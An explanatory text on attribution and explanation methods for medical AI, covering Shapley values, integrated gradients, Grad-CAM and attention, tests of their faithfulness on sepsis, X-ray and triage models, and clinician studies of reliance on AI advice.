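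LIME uses only the model's outputs, but it requires them for many altered copies of the input. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Explaining one prediction by an image network took about ten minutes.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network allows a more direct calculation. Its *gradient* for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient at the patient's scan can be misleading, because when the predicted probability of pneumonia is already close to 1, small changes to the scan barely alter it, even in the region that led to the prediction.

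Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by collecting gradients on the way to the scan. The software starts with a baseline, usually a black image, and brightens it in small equal steps until it becomes the woman's chest X-ray. At every step it computes the gradient for each pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel's brightness:

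IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

In the formula, *x* is the X-ray, *x*′ is the baseline, *F* is the model's output and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the X-ray. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the X-ray and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and they recommend checking the total each time.

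With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in a chest X-ray has the same value in the baseline and the scan, so its score is zero however the model uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so the air around a collapsed lung may receive almost no credit even if the model relies on it. A blurred copy of the scan can serve as the baseline instead, but using it changes the question being asked, just as using a different reference patient does.

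Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline and so sets the output. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. The researchers call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

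The user needs the model's gradients to run this method, which normally means having the model itself. The method doesn't work for the sepsis alert, because the output of a decision tree changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Grad-CAM

Many of the heat maps that radiologists see come from Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It works on image models with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM usually uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, because they capture complex patterns but still record where each one is.

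The user chooses an output, such as the model's score for pneumonia. The software computes how much that score would change with each cell of each map, and averages the results to get one weight per map. It multiplies every map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ)

Here *y* is the score for pneumonia, *A*ₖ is the *k*th feature map, *i* and *j* mark a cell's position, and *Z* is the number of cells in the map. Suppose there are two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. A cell with the values 4 and 2 gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and is highlighted. A cell with the values 0 and 3 gets −0.9, which the software sets to zero, so a region that counts against pneumonia looks the same as one that makes no difference.

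The heat map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide. The smooth edges of the coloured area would come from stretching the grid over the image, so a radiologist can't use them to judge whether the model picked out a small nodule or the rib next to it. The colours also don't add up to the model's output, so the map doesn't show how many percentage points a red area contributed.

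Grad-CAM is fast because it needs one forward pass through the model and a partial backward pass. But the user needs access to the gradients and feature maps inside the network.

### Attribution for language models

A language model that only sorts patients into categories can be treated much like a risk score. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They applied six attribution methods to its final layer and traced the scores back to the input text. This required full access to the model.

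When a model answers in text, the user first has to decide which output to explain. This is simple if the prompt asks for a one-word diagnosis. Suppose the probability that the next word is "sepsis" is 70% with the full notes and 45% without the sentence about lactate. That sentence scores 25 percentage points. The software can repeat this for every sentence, or average each sentence's effect over combinations of the other sentences to get Shapley values.

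Removing one sentence at a time takes little computation but can count the same effect twice. In the three-feature example, removing only the lactate lowers the risk by 35 points, removing only the blood pressure also lowers it by 35, and removing only the age lowers it by 10. These add up to 80, although there are only 50 points to explain.

#### Long replies

A full reply has no single probability that stands for its diagnosis. Instead, the software can feed a finished reply back into the model with the altered notes and read off the probability of each fragment. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this with eight small open models. The model doesn't have to generate a new reply, so chance doesn't affect the comparison. But the probabilities depend on the reply's wording as well as its diagnosis. "This is most likely sepsis" may become less probable only because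 "Sepsis is the likeliest cause" has become more probable.

Scoring only the sentence that names the diagnosis can also make an important finding look unimportant. If the reply has already mentioned "a raised lactate" by then, deleting the lactate from the notes may hardly change the probability of "sepsis", because the model can still read it in the reply.

Long texts also produce too many scores to read. If the notes have 1,000 fragments and the reply has 300, there are 300,000 pairs to score. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences instead, partly because single words are ambiguous out of context. The paper calls the attribution of free text "fundamentally ill-posed".

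#### Closed models

Users of a commercial model often see only the text it produces. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) estimated Shapley values for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini from text alone. They treated each symptom of a hypothetical patient as a feature, sent the model different combinations of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. A separate program scored how similar each reply was in meaning to the reply for the full list of symptoms, and they used this score as *v*.

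Testing every combination of 10 symptoms takes 1,024 calls to the model, and 20 symptoms take more than a million. Each call costs more with a reasoning model. The model can also give different replies to the same symptoms, and the scores then no longer add up. Naudot and colleagues made the scores add up by storing one reply per combination and reusing it, but warned that this can make the model look more consistent than it is.

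Similarity between answers is a risky measure in medicine, because "sepsis is likely" and "sepsis is unlikely" share most of their words and may be scored as similar. A hospital could avoid this by running the model repeatedly, making it choose from a fixed list of diagnoses each time, and counting how often it picks sepsis.

Rezaee and colleagues avoid repeated calls to the target model by training a small substitute model on a large collection of its prompts and replies. The substitute learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which reply sentences, and can then score a new reply without contacting the provider. They tested the method on several models, including GPT-4o-mini. Because the scores show which sentences usually go together, they are weaker evidence about one patient's prediction than deleting a sentence from the prompt and running the target model again. Rezaee and colleagues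 describe the method as observational rather than causal.

#### Attention weights

Most language models compute *attention weights* as they process text. For each fragment of text, these weights determine how much information the model takes from every other fragment available to it. Software can display the weights as highlighted words, which look like an attribution, but they don't measure how much each word contributed to the prediction.

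An attention weight measures how much the model took from a position in the text, but not how that affected the answer. A model might take a lot of information from the word "lactate" and then cancel out its effect in a later layer. In later layers, the position of "lactate" also holds information from the words around it, so a high weight there may have little to do with lactate. A large model also has many sets of weights in each layer, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Sundararajan and colleagues made a related point about an older type of network, in which attention was only one of several routes from input to output.

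In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared integrated gradients with combined attention weights on a small model that classifies film reviews. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", whereas the attention weights often highlighted punctuation and a marker at the start of the text. The comparison doesn't show which method is more faithful, because Kancharla judged them largely by whether the highlighted words made sense.

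### What an outside user can run

A hospital that buys access to a closed model can run only the methods that work from its outputs:

| Method | Access it needs | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Numerical outputs for altered inputs | Yes, if the vendor allows enough test queries |
| TreeSHAP | The decision trees | No |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | No |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | No |
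| Probability of a fixed reply | The probability of each fragment of a given text | Only if the provider returns it |
| llmSHAP | Text replies to altered prompts | Yes |
| Attention weights | The model's internal layers | No |

Even when a hospital can run a model on altered inputs, it may need the vendor's help. A sepsis alert built into the record system reads its values straight from the chart, and nobody should enter a false lactate into a real patient's record to test the alert. The hospital needs a test copy that accepts invented patient data, and it should ask for one in the contract. For a commercial language model, the hospital also has to decide whether it may send hundreds of altered copies of a patient's notes to an outside company.

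The vendor can run any method that suits its model and display the result, as it does with most heat maps. The hospital then depends on the vendor's choice of reference and method. Two correct methods can give different scores for the same patient. Even a correctly computed score may be a poor guide to the model, so how well it reflects the model needs separate testing.

### What an attribution asserts

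The lactate score in the first example means that the model's output for this patient is 50 points higher than for a 40-year-old with normal lactate and blood pressure, and that the Shapley rule assigns 21.7 of those points to her lactate value. This can be true even if she doesn't have sepsis.

The attribution also does not show what caused her illness. Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that the calculation changes the model's inputs, not the things in the world that they represent. Entering a normal lactate lowers the small model's output to 20%, but a treatment that lowers the woman's lactate may not affect the infection. Likewise, an attribution for the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death would correctly give asthma a negative score, even though asthma does not protect patients.

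## Testing whether an attribution can be trusted

Suppose the hospital also has software that reads chest X-rays. It gives the woman with suspected sepsis a 64% chance of pneumonia and overlays a heat map on her scan, with a red patch at the base of the left lung. The radiologist sees a faint shadow there and accepts the result. But some attribution methods would produce much the same map for a model that had learned nothing about pneumonia, so looking at the map is not enough to test it.

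### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a network's weights, the parameters it learned in training, with random numbers. The tester starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the image, drawing a new map at each stage. By the end, nothing remains of the network's training, so a map that described what the network had learned should look very different.

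Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive gradients as it works back from the output to the image, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer's weights were random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in an image without using a model.

Integrated gradients were harder to judge, because someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed how much they changed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, which carries the image into the map. But the pattern of which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it vanished almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

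Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed. This test would suit the sepsis alert, which consists of decision trees and has no layers to randomise. The vendor could retrain it on shuffled patient outcomes and see whether the list of scored features stays the same.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* sets no numerical threshold for passing its randomisation test. A veterinary study, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, suggests a sensible one, the similarity between the maps of two different images. If the map from the randomised model resembles the original more than that, it has kept information that randomisation should have removed. In the same study, randomising only the last block of a network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps from one method,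 LeGrad, still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals.

A method's result on one model does not carry over to another. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) tested eight methods on two sets of medical images. Five failed the randomisation test on one set and two on the other. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. A vendor therefore can't rely on Grad-CAM's good result from 2018 and has to test its own model. The hospital has to ask the vendor for the result, because the test changes the model's weights and so requires access to them.

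### Deleting the top-scored inputs

An attribution map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong inputs. To check the scores, the tester removes the highest-scoring inputs, reruns the model and records how far the output falls, then repeats the process with randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

Suppose removing the two top-scored inputs, lactate and blood pressure, lowers the woman's predicted sepsis risk from 78% to 40%, while removing two random inputs lowers it to 74% on average. Researchers call the 38-point drop *comprehensiveness*. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only the top-scored inputs are kept, and a smaller drop is better. If lactate and blood pressure alone still produce a predicted risk of 70%, sufficiency is 8 points. An attribution passes only if it clearly beats random scores on both measures.

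The result depends on what "remove" means. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven ways of drawing heat maps for a breast MRI model. They removed patches of the scan in order of importance and averaged the model's confidence along the way, so a lower figure means a more faithful map. The table gives three of their methods and a random order:

| Order of removal | Patches turned black | Patches set to the scan's darkest value | Model made to ignore the patches |
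|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM looks slightly worse than chance when patches are blacked out, but clearly better than chance when the model ignores those patches instead. The black was far darker than anything in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think such artificial images disrupt the model's output whichever patches the tester covers. They stress that the ranking of the methods changes too, but the top two barely differ in any column of the results. The bigger problem is that a poor way of removing patches can make a useful map look worthless. A vendor could also try several removal methods and report the most flattering result, so the hospital should have the vendor name at least two methods before testing starts.

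#### Hospital records

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran deletion tests on models closer to the sepsis alert. They used MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records, and three kinds of neural network to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. This made nine combinations of model and task. They combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score, and counted how often each method beat random scores:

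| Method | Combinations in which it beat random scores |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Chefer's method weights a model's attention maps by their gradients, so it works only on the six combinations with attention layers. It beat integrated gradients in four of those six and ran about 15 times faster. Raw attention weights are a poor attribution, but a good attribution method can evidently use them.

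The results may understate how well LIME performs, because Fan and colleagues gave it only 200 altered copies of each patient's record, and its scores are unstable with so few. The table also shows the number of wins but not their size.

Fan and colleagues recommend against Kernel SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models, partly because of the computing time. Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death with Kernel SHAP would take an estimated 300 hours, or about eight seconds each. That is too slow for regular checks of a whole hospital population, but a doctor on call could wait eight seconds for one patient's explanation.

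Adding attention layers to make a model easier to explain, as they suggest, may worsen its performance on some tasks. They report no harm to performance, and the figures for death and length of stay were close. For ketoacidosis, however, the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are right, fell from 0.168 to 0.057. A measure that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold barely changed, so a different threshold might restore the F1 score. A hospital should check this before accepting a new model for its explanations.

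#### Triage notes with planted causes

In real records, nobody knows for certain which inputs the model used. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) addressed this problem partly by generating the cases with a program. The audit covered small language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of text. Each invented emergency-department note contained neutral background and one or two clinical signs that determined its urgency, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. A third of the notes also contained an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family.

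For the smallest model, he removed between 1% and 50% of the words, starting with the highest scores, and averaged the drop in probability. He also measured how many of the top-scored words came from the planted signs, using only notes the model had classified correctly:

| Method | Average drop in probability | Top words from the planted signs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 43 points | 55% |
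| LIME | 46 points | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 45 points | 48% |
| Random scores | 6 points | 33% |

All three methods easily beat random scores in the deletion test, though about half of their top words were not among the signs a doctor would look for. The method that removes one word at a time matched those signs best but did worst in the deletion test. The differences were small, but a hospital choosing a method by how medical its highlighted words looked would have picked the least faithful one.

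One triage note describes a woman who has been seizing for over five minutes and is in shock. Kernel SHAP gave 27 points to "seizing" and 22 to "emergency", a word that appears only because she "presents to the emergency department". The model may really have relied on this irrelevant word, since it was right on only 64% of the triage notes. Removing one word at a time, however, gave "emergency" only 3 points.

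Delaunay's strictest test used trigger words that could not be guessed from medical knowledge. He told the models to rate a harmless note as needing immediate care if it contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". In the 28 tests where a model followed the instruction and both words were present, Kernel SHAP ranked both at the top every time. LIME found 89% of the code words. Removing one word at a time found 71%, because the remaining code word kept the probability of an immediate-care rating high. When any one of three code words was enough to trigger the rating, Kernel SHAP still found them all, but LIME found only 57%.

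### Comparing methods and repeat runs

Kernel SHAP and LIME test a random sample of input combinations, so two runs on the same patient can give different lists. Delaunay compared shorter runs with a run of 1,024 combinations on ten texts. The fifth of the words that Kernel SHAP ranked most important overlapped with the longer run's by only 63% with 128 combinations and by 84% with 512. For a screen that shows five inputs, a reasonable pass mark would be the same five in 95 of 100 repeat runs. TreeSHAP, which the sepsis alert can use, computes exact values and would pass automatically, so consistency is necessary but is little evidence that an attribution is faithful to the model.

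The tester can also compare different methods on the same prediction. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME by how strongly each concentrated its scores on the chest. For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.79, but LIME's correlations with them ranged from 0.06 to 0.45. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

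There is no natural pass mark for agreement between attribution methods, since poor methods can agree because they all trace the outlines of the ribs, and correct methods can disagree. Disagreement is still a useful warning. If SHAP highlights the left lung and LIME highlights the shoulder, the radiologist shouldn't see either map until a deletion test has shown which region affects the output.

### Comparing a heat map with the region experts marked

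Radiologists often judge a heat map by whether it covers the abnormality. To test this, experts outline the abnormality on each scan without seeing the map. The *hit rate* is the share of scans in which the map's hottest point falls inside the outline. A stricter measure is the area where the map and the outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

An attribution map should at least perform better than chance. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* compares the share of the attribution inside a lesion with the lesion's share of the image. If the lesion fills 5% of the scan, an uninformative map would place about 5% of its attribution there. A stricter test is whether the map matches the performance of other radiologists.

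*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used the CheXlocalize dataset to compare seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating findings. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same scans as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the human benchmark, and its overlap score was about a quarter lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 65.9% lower.

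The models in CheXlocalize are now old, but the gap is similar in newer work. On 520 findings from the same benchmark, Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 57.5% for their convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's map hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the hospital that supplied its training data, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time in Vietnam.

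None of this measures faithfulness. For the collapsed-lung models that relied on the chest drain, a faithful map would fail because it would highlight the drain instead of the area the radiologist outlined, while a map that always coloured the largest dark area in the chest, regardless of the model, might pass. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether poor results came from the model or the saliency method. Their networks recognised tubes and other devices almost perfectly, yet the hottest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place, or the networks recognised these patients by something other than the device.

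The comparison tests localisation, meaning whether the software can show where the abnormality is, and indicates how plausible a radiologist will find the map. For localisation, Arun and colleagues recommend a model trained to detect or outline abnormalities. All eight saliency methods they tested did worse than such models.

#### Whether a map reveals a wrong answer

Vendors usually offer heat maps as a safeguard, assuming the radiologist will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 25,554 X-rays from the US and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their models flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to catch.

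One study measured how concentrated each attribution map was on the chest, compared with a map spread evenly over the whole image. The convolutional network's maps were about 1.6 times as concentrated there as the even map, whether the flag was right or wrong. Adding this measure to the model's confidence improved the detection of wrong flags negligibly at best.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the hospital where the network was trained, selecting by map concentration slightly increased the share of wrong flags. A warning system tuned there would have treated concentrated maps as a sign of error and misjudged the Hanoi cases, where flags with such maps were more often right.

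Chapagai and colleagues give a further reason not to treat the Grad-CAM map as independent evidence for the model's score. In this type of network, before the software sets negative values to zero, the values in the map add up to the raw score, apart from a constant, so the map shows how that score is spread across the image.

The measure is crude because it records only whether the colour lies on the chest. It would miss a map that highlights the wrong lobe, which a radiologist might notice. The maps had passed the randomisation test, so they did reflect what the models had learned, but that was not enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

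### A shortcut on a chest X-ray

Suppose the pneumonia model was trained on X-rays from a hospital, where many patients had pneumonia, and an outpatient clinic, where few did. Radiographers at each site put a metal marker in the corner of the image, and the two sites' markers have different shapes. The model can raise its accuracy on this data by recognising the hospital's marker.

If the model relies on the hospital's metal marker, the heat map will probably show a red spot in the corner of the woman's scan. The radiologist needs no technical knowledge to see that a piece of metal beside the woman's shoulder cannot be a sign of pneumonia. The committee can confirm that the marker affects the prediction by pasting the clinic's marker over the hospital's and rerunning the model.

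Now suppose the markers are identical, but the hospital's X-ray machine sharpens its images and gives the lungs a slightly grainier texture. A model that uses the texture may highlight the base of the left lung, where the woman also has a faint shadow. The invented results below are for one model that uses the marker and one that uses the texture:

| Change to the woman's X-ray | Risk from the marker model | Risk from the texture model |
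|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| Cover the red area on the heat map | 30% | 22% |
| Replace the marker with the clinic's | 28% | 64% |
| Process the image as the clinic would | 64% | 31% |

The texture model's map could pass every test in this section. It would change if the tester randomised the weights, it could be the same on every run, and it overlaps the radiologist's outline. Covering the red area lowers the predicted risk, because this removes the texture along with the lung. Only the test in the last row exposes the shortcut, because it changes the texture without changing the woman's lungs, but somebody has to suspect the image processing before running it.

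The chest drain lies between these cases. It is visible, but it often sits close to the collapsed lung, and a Grad-CAM cell may be wide enough to cover both. If the red area includes the edge of the lung, the radiologist may assume the model used the edge. Measuring accuracy in patients without a drain would show whether the model relied on the drain instead. A later study by Adebayo and others, cited in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026), also found that explanations may fail to reveal such false cues.

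### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Rudin would replace black boxes with interpretable models, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) called the current methods of explaining black boxes a "false hope" for health care. Hatherley and colleagues defend these methods but accept that no single technique will solve the problem of black-box medicine. The tests support some of each side's premises.

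Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP beat random scores on all nine combinations of clinical model and task, and Kernel SHAP found every interchangeable code word. LIME and DeepLIFT did worse than random scores in a third of the combinations. According to Hatherley and colleagues, the critics' main premise is that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, so any match between the two is a matter of chance. The part about chance is wrong for integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, though it is closer to the truth for LIME and DeepLIFT.

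Rudin argues that only the model itself would be a completely faithful explanation, which is true of explanations meant to cover everything the model does. A narrower statement can be exactly right, such as "with a normal lactate, this model would have given this patient a risk of 20%". Problems arise when a doctor treats a list of attribution scores as a complete explanation of the model.

The critics make a stronger objection when they say that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. The texture model is an example, and Delaunay's code words show the same limit in text. Kernel SHAP ranked both words at the top whether the rule required either word or both, so its scores could not distinguish the two rules, although scores for pairs of words usually could.

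Hatherley and colleagues list Ghassemi and her co-authors among the critics who distinguish an explanation from a justification, because knowing how a model reached its output does not show that a doctor should accept it. The X-ray results support this, since a map on the correct part of the body was hardly any evidence that the flag was correct. Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations can help to justify a decision when they come with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. In the X-ray study, though, the map added almost nothing to the evidence from the model's confidence.

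The defenders also argue that explanations give doctors a "functional understanding", meaning that doctors can predict how the output would change with different inputs. The deletion test measures something close to this. Good attributions do identify inputs that change the output, but they are less reliable about the size of the change. In the small three-feature model, subtracting lactate's score gave an estimated risk of 33%, when the true figure was 20%.

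Hatherley and colleagues defend AI explanations against the charge that they can be biased or encourage too much trust. They reply that human explanations have the same faults and that medicine relies on them anyway. None of these tests compares software with doctors, so they don't settle whether the faults are the same. But a vendor's faulty method affects patients at every hospital that buys it, not just the patients of one doctor with a bad habit of explanation. Hatherley and colleagues mention combining several explanations as one remedy. That could steady a method whose results vary between runs, but averaging a map that highlights the lung with one that highlights the shoulder would hide a disagreement that ought to worry the radiologist.

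Even if attribution failed completely, that would not prove Rudin's claim that interpretable models can replace black-box models. They would have to be accurate enough, which is plausible for a sepsis score but harder to achieve for images. *MedicalPatchNet* describes one attempt, a chest X-ray model that scores small patches of the image separately and combines the scores. Its map displays those scores, so it accurately shows which patches contributed to the output, but not whether a patch scored highly because of fluid or because of the hospital's image processing.

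On this evidence, the hospital can reasonably use SHAP scores to look for shortcuts in the sepsis alert if the scores pass a deletion test on that model. It has much less reason to offer the heat map as a check on the woman's 64%. The defenders' best argument for showing the map anyway is a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. No test of the model can confirm or refute that finding.

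## Testing explanations with clinicians

An explanation's usefulness depends on who reads it, so testing it requires an experiment with clinicians. Researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, show the explanation for only some of them, and compare the decisions made with and without it. Many studies only ask clinicians what they think of the explanation.

### What ratings leave out

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of medical explanations. The evaluations typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians, and most tested SHAP or Grad-CAM. Clinicians viewed the explanations positively in 20 studies and neutrally in the other 11. Two of the studies suggest that positive views don't guarantee better performance. In one, LIME explanations of a heart patient's risk made clinicians more confident but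 did not change their decisions. In the other, clinicians who found the explanations easier to understand tended to perform worse.

People can also prefer the format that misleads them. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with what they believed were four different AI models. On average, they ranked the one with text explanations best and the one with heat maps worst, and they thought the heat-map model was 17% less accurate. All four gave equally accurate advice, but the text explanations were the ones that led people to accept wrong advice.

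Clinicians may also not mind whether an explanation is faithful. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They saw two attribution methods give different reasons for the same alert, and most were not greatly concerned as long as the alert was accurate. Every alert in the interviews was correct, which made the disagreement easy to dismiss. Their attitude is reasonable at the bedside, but it means a hospital can't rely on its clinicians to notice an unfaithful explanation.

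A more objective measure, *acceptance*, is how far a clinician moves towards the AI's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order before operations, first unaided and then with an AI prediction. They saw six cases with the prediction alone, six with SHAP scores added, and six with both SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The residents moved about 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's with the prediction alone, 59% with SHAP and 73% with the interpretation. This suggests that doctors find SHAP scores more persuasive when a clinical interpretation accompanies them. But acceptance doesn't show whether decisions improved, because it rises just as much when doctors move towards a bad estimate.

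Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023), in *Deciphering Diagnoses*, found a similar problem with text explanations. Three doctors agreed more often with the diagnoses they were given after reading a language model's explanations, although 5% to 30% of the explanations contained potential errors.

Rankings of different systems are also hard to interpret because a physician has to put one answer first even if all of them are wrong. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged 315 cases. They trusted the visible reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in 84% of cases when it could use tools such as a literature search. They also ranked the final answers of three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer in first place as overreliance, but when all three answers are wrong, the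 physician may have no intention of using the one ranked first.

Clinicians' ratings of explanations are sometimes accurate. In an ultrasound study, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*) found that the clinicians who said the explanations had helped were mostly the ones whose estimates had improved. The clinicians could judge this only after using the explanations, and their age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

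### Counting right and wrong advice separately

A doctor can respond to AI advice in four ways:

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

A good explanation would reduce both underreliance and overreliance. Many explanations instead make doctors more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, which reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is right.

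Suppose doctors review 100 past sepsis alerts and decide whether each patient has sepsis. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The explanation raises agreement with right advice from 75% to 85%, and with wrong advice from 30% to 50%:

| Cases | Advice followed without the explanation | Advice followed with it | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right: 80 | 60 | 68 | +8 |
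| AI wrong: 20 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| **Correct decisions, of 100** | **74** | **78** | **+4** |

The doctors make four more correct decisions even though their overreliance has risen by two thirds. If the AI were right in only 60 of the 100 cases, the same change in behaviour would gain six correct decisions and lose eight. In general,

net change per 100 cases = 100 × [*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*]

where *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* is the rise in agreement with right advice and *b* is the rise in agreement with wrong advice. With *a* at 0.10 and *b* at 0.20, the explanation helps only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

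The total also gives every error the same weight. If the four new errors were missed cases of sepsis, and the eight corrected decisions only spared patients unnecessary antibiotics, the hospital should not use the explanation, even though the score was higher with it.

This calculation requires cases in which the AI is wrong, and some experiments leave them out. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge. In that study, an explanation that led clinicians to accept all of the AI's advice would have scored very well.

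The experiment also needs some clinicians who see the AI's answer without an explanation. If it only compares clinicians who have no AI with clinicians who see both the answer and the explanation, any improvement may come entirely from the answer.

### Step-by-step text for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger tests of written explanations, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification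 for each, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those given short answers, and 9.7 points higher than those given lists. Each group had 23 to 30 radiologists, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the comparison with short answers runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Radiologists in the three AI groups found the help about equally useful, so one could not tell from their opinions which format worked best.

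#### Better explanations or better answers

Asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. Its short answers were right in 75% of cases and its step-by-step answers in 80%. When it listed five diagnoses, the top one was right in 65% of cases, and the list included the right one in 80%. Part of the benefit of the step-by-step text may therefore have come from more accurate advice.

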